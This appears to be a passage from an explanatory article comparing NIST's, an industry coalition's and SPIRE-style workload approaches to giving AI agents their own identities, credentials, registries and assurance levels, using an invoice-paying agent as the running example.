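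NIST's post mainly covers old mistakes: shared credentials, long-lived keys, broad access, agents that run under a user's local account, and too much reliance on human approval. The incidents at Drift, Moltbook and Smithery support this emphasis, since ordinary precautions could have prevented or limited much of the damage. These mistakes explain less about the email attack on invoice 4711, which can succeed even when a company has avoided the first four. NIST acknowledges that agents also bring new problems.

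All three positions would give the invoice agent its own identifier, short-lived credentials and a token that names Alice separately. They conflict mainly over what else the company has to record and check. If a developer updates the agent's model, a company that treats the agent as an ordinary workload may see no reason to change anything, because the same program is still running in the same place. Under the coalition's stricter example, the agent can't make payments until somebody signs a new manifest. That could delay suppliers' payments by a day, but it would also stop an attacker's model. The AIMS draft allows such a check without requiring it, so the company still has to decide whether to require it.

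The coalition's registry lists each agent's owner, version and risk level, while SPIRE's registration entries determine which agents get a certificate. Retiring the invoice agent in the registry doesn't delete its SPIRE entry, so the company needs to derive one list from the other or automatically check that they match.

The two approaches also differ over how sure a company must be of an agent's identity. The coalition borrows NIST's identity assurance levels, and would let low-risk agents make unverified claims about themselves at the lowest level, IAL1. NIST wrote those levels for people, and its 2025 revision gave IAL1 a different purpose. A supplier that reads "IAL1" in an agent's record could therefore overestimate how much had been checked. The workload approach instead describes the evidence itself, such as which platform confirmed the program's identity, but the supplier then has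 to judge that evidence.

NIST's project leans towards existing standards. Booth and colleagues proposed applying them to software and AI agents together. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, describes agents as an expansion of the automation that companies have used for well over a decade. South argues for common standards because, if every vendor invents its own agent identity system, developers have to build a new connection for each one, and each system brings its own weaknesses.

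None of the positions helps much when the company doesn't control the agent. If a customer gives a shopping agent his bank password, the bank can't register the agent, attest its code or issue it a certificate, and may not be able to tell it from the customer. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is exploring how to give agents authenticators linked to a user's identity, but the work is at an early stage. NIST expects customers to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.
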